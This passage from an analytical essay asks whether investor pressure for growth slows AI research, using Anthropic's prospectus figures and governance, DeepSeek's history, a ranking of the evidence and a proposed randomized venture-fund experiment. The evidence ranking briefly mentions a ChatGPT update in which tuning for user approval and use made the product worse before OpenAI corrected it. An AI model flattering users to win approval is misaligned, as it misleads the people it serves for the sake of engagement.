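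Anthropic's growth supported its research mainly by attracting capital, and only recently by producing cash. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to fund research at the first half's rate for about six years without selling anything. But investors would hardly have provided so much money to a company with no sales.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook had estimated 140 percent before the prospectus came out. Like Anthropic's fast revenue growth, the higher figure suggests that its products became more useful as its sales rose. But it doesn't show that heavy use improved them, since the research might have produced the same models with half as many customers.

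Higher research spending doesn't necessarily mean more progress, either. A company could double its research budget and spend it all on features for the next release, while dropping a slower project that might have mattered more in ten years. Both kinds of work appear under the same heading in the accounts, so readers can't tell whether one has crowded out the other.

Anthropic has some protection from investors who might want it to grow at any cost. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amodei, its chief executive, says the company has given up revenue for other goals. By his account, it lost several hundred million dollars by cutting off access to its models in China, and it lost business by holding back Mythos, a model unusually good at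 finding security flaws. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development of AI without similar limits on the rest of the industry.

Other companies have avoided the pressure because they didn't need sales. The Chinese model maker DeepSeek spent its early years on money from its founder's hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that matched some of the best American systems and that anyone could download. By September 2026 its annualised revenue was only about $1 billion, according to TMTPost, and it was seeking a valuation of $74 billion. DeepSeek shows that a company can make technical progress without chasing revenue. Safe Superintelligence has had similar freedom but hasn't released a product, so its results can't be judged yet. Companies that failed under the same conditions would be much less well known than DeepSeek, and nobody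 has counted them.

### Which evidence is strongest

On the question of whether chasing growth reduces progress, the evidence ranks roughly as follows:

1. The ChatGPT update comes first, because the developer itself identified the measure that made the product worse. It concerned approval and use, and OpenAI began to correct it within days.
2. Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on the other side. They show research and revenue rising together at one exceptional company, though nobody knows what it would have achieved with slower growth.
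3. Lee and Kim have by far the largest sample, but they found a correlation among older companies.
4. The computing contracts prove that growth forecasts drive spending. Their effect on research is unknown and could go either way.
5. The misstated revenue figures say a lot about honesty and very little about progress.

The evidence lacks a comparison of similar AI companies whose investors demanded different amounts of growth. A venture firm could provide one by exempting a random half of its new companies from revenue targets for two years. It would have to choose a measure of technical progress for each company in advance, then compare both progress and company value several years later.

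The average firm invests in too few companies to run this test. Suppose 40 percent of companies with growth targets reach their technical milestone, against 50 percent of those without. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a firm would need nearly 400 companies in each group. The average firm in Gompers and colleagues' survey invests in four a year, so it would need almost two centuries. Y Combinator, which funds well over a hundred companies at a time, could reach that number in a few years.
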